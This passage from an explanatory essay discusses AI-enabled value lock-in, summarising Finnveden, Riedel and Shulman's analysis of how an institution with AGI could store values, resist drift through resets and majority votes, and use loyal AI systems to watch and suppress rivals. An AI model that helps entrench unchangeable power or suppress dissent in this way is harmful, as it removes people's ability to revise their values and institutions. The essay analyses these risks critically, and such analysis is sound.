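AI might also preserve values that people would otherwise give up. *Lock-in* is a state in which certain values or institutions persist for a very long time whatever else changes. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give the example of an extremely long-lasting totalitarian government.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) tries to explain how values could outlast the conditions that produced them. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution that wanted to preserve its values would then have to solve three problems.

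1. It has to record the values. Written rules are a poor record because later readers interpret them differently, as judges do with old constitutions. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind, either a copy of a human brain or an AI system designed for the purpose, and ask it what to do in new situations. Computers can correct copying errors almost perfectly, and the institution could keep copies in many places.
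2. It has to stop its AI systems from drifting away from those values as they learn. It could return them regularly to a tested earlier state, or start up a fresh copy of the original mind for important decisions. It could also let many systems judge each case separately and follow the majority.
3. It has to survive. If it already had more economic and military power than everyone else together, it could use loyal AI systems to watch for rivals and stop them from building comparable weapons or institutions.

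A majority vote is surprisingly effective. If each system has a 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority of 5 systems will be wrong about 0.9% of the time, and the majority of 15 about once in 30,000 cases. But this works only if the systems make their mistakes independently, since fifteen copies with the same flaw would all be wrong on the same cases.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that it would be feasible, and accept that few people might want an institution they could never change. It would require a way to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, which nobody has yet found. A world government or a single dominant power would also have to come first, so extreme lock-in is improbable within the next few decades.

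Values might also stabilize without any such plan. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a world in which technology has stopped advancing, people no longer die of old age, and AI systems can serve any goal equally well. Generations would then replace each other very slowly or not at all, no invention would disrupt people's lives, and no set of values would give its holders an advantage. Because of habit, values now lag behind changes in conditions by decades, and in such a world that lag could become permanent.

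Lock-in would also keep reasons from changing people's values. The surest way to prevent drift is to prevent any thinking that could lead to it, and Finnveden and colleagues mention that a very cautious institution might halt progress in philosophy. Even good new arguments would have no effect if reformers couldn't present them to anyone.

An institution like this could protect liberal democracy from pressures that might otherwise destroy it, or it could equally well enforce reverence for one religion. In both cases, extrapolation would fail. If Britain had locked in its values in 1850, it would have kept its ban on slavery, but women would still be unable to vote in parliamentary elections. Britons of that time could have described this as protecting their moral progress, even though it would have prevented any further progress.

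People could avoid part of this problem by locking in a procedure instead of its results. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. If those people were the whole electorate, AI systems could guarantee fair elections indefinitely while the voters' values kept changing.

The timing of any lock-in of values would matter a great deal. If early job losses made people temporarily less tolerant, locking in values during those years would make the drop in tolerance permanent.
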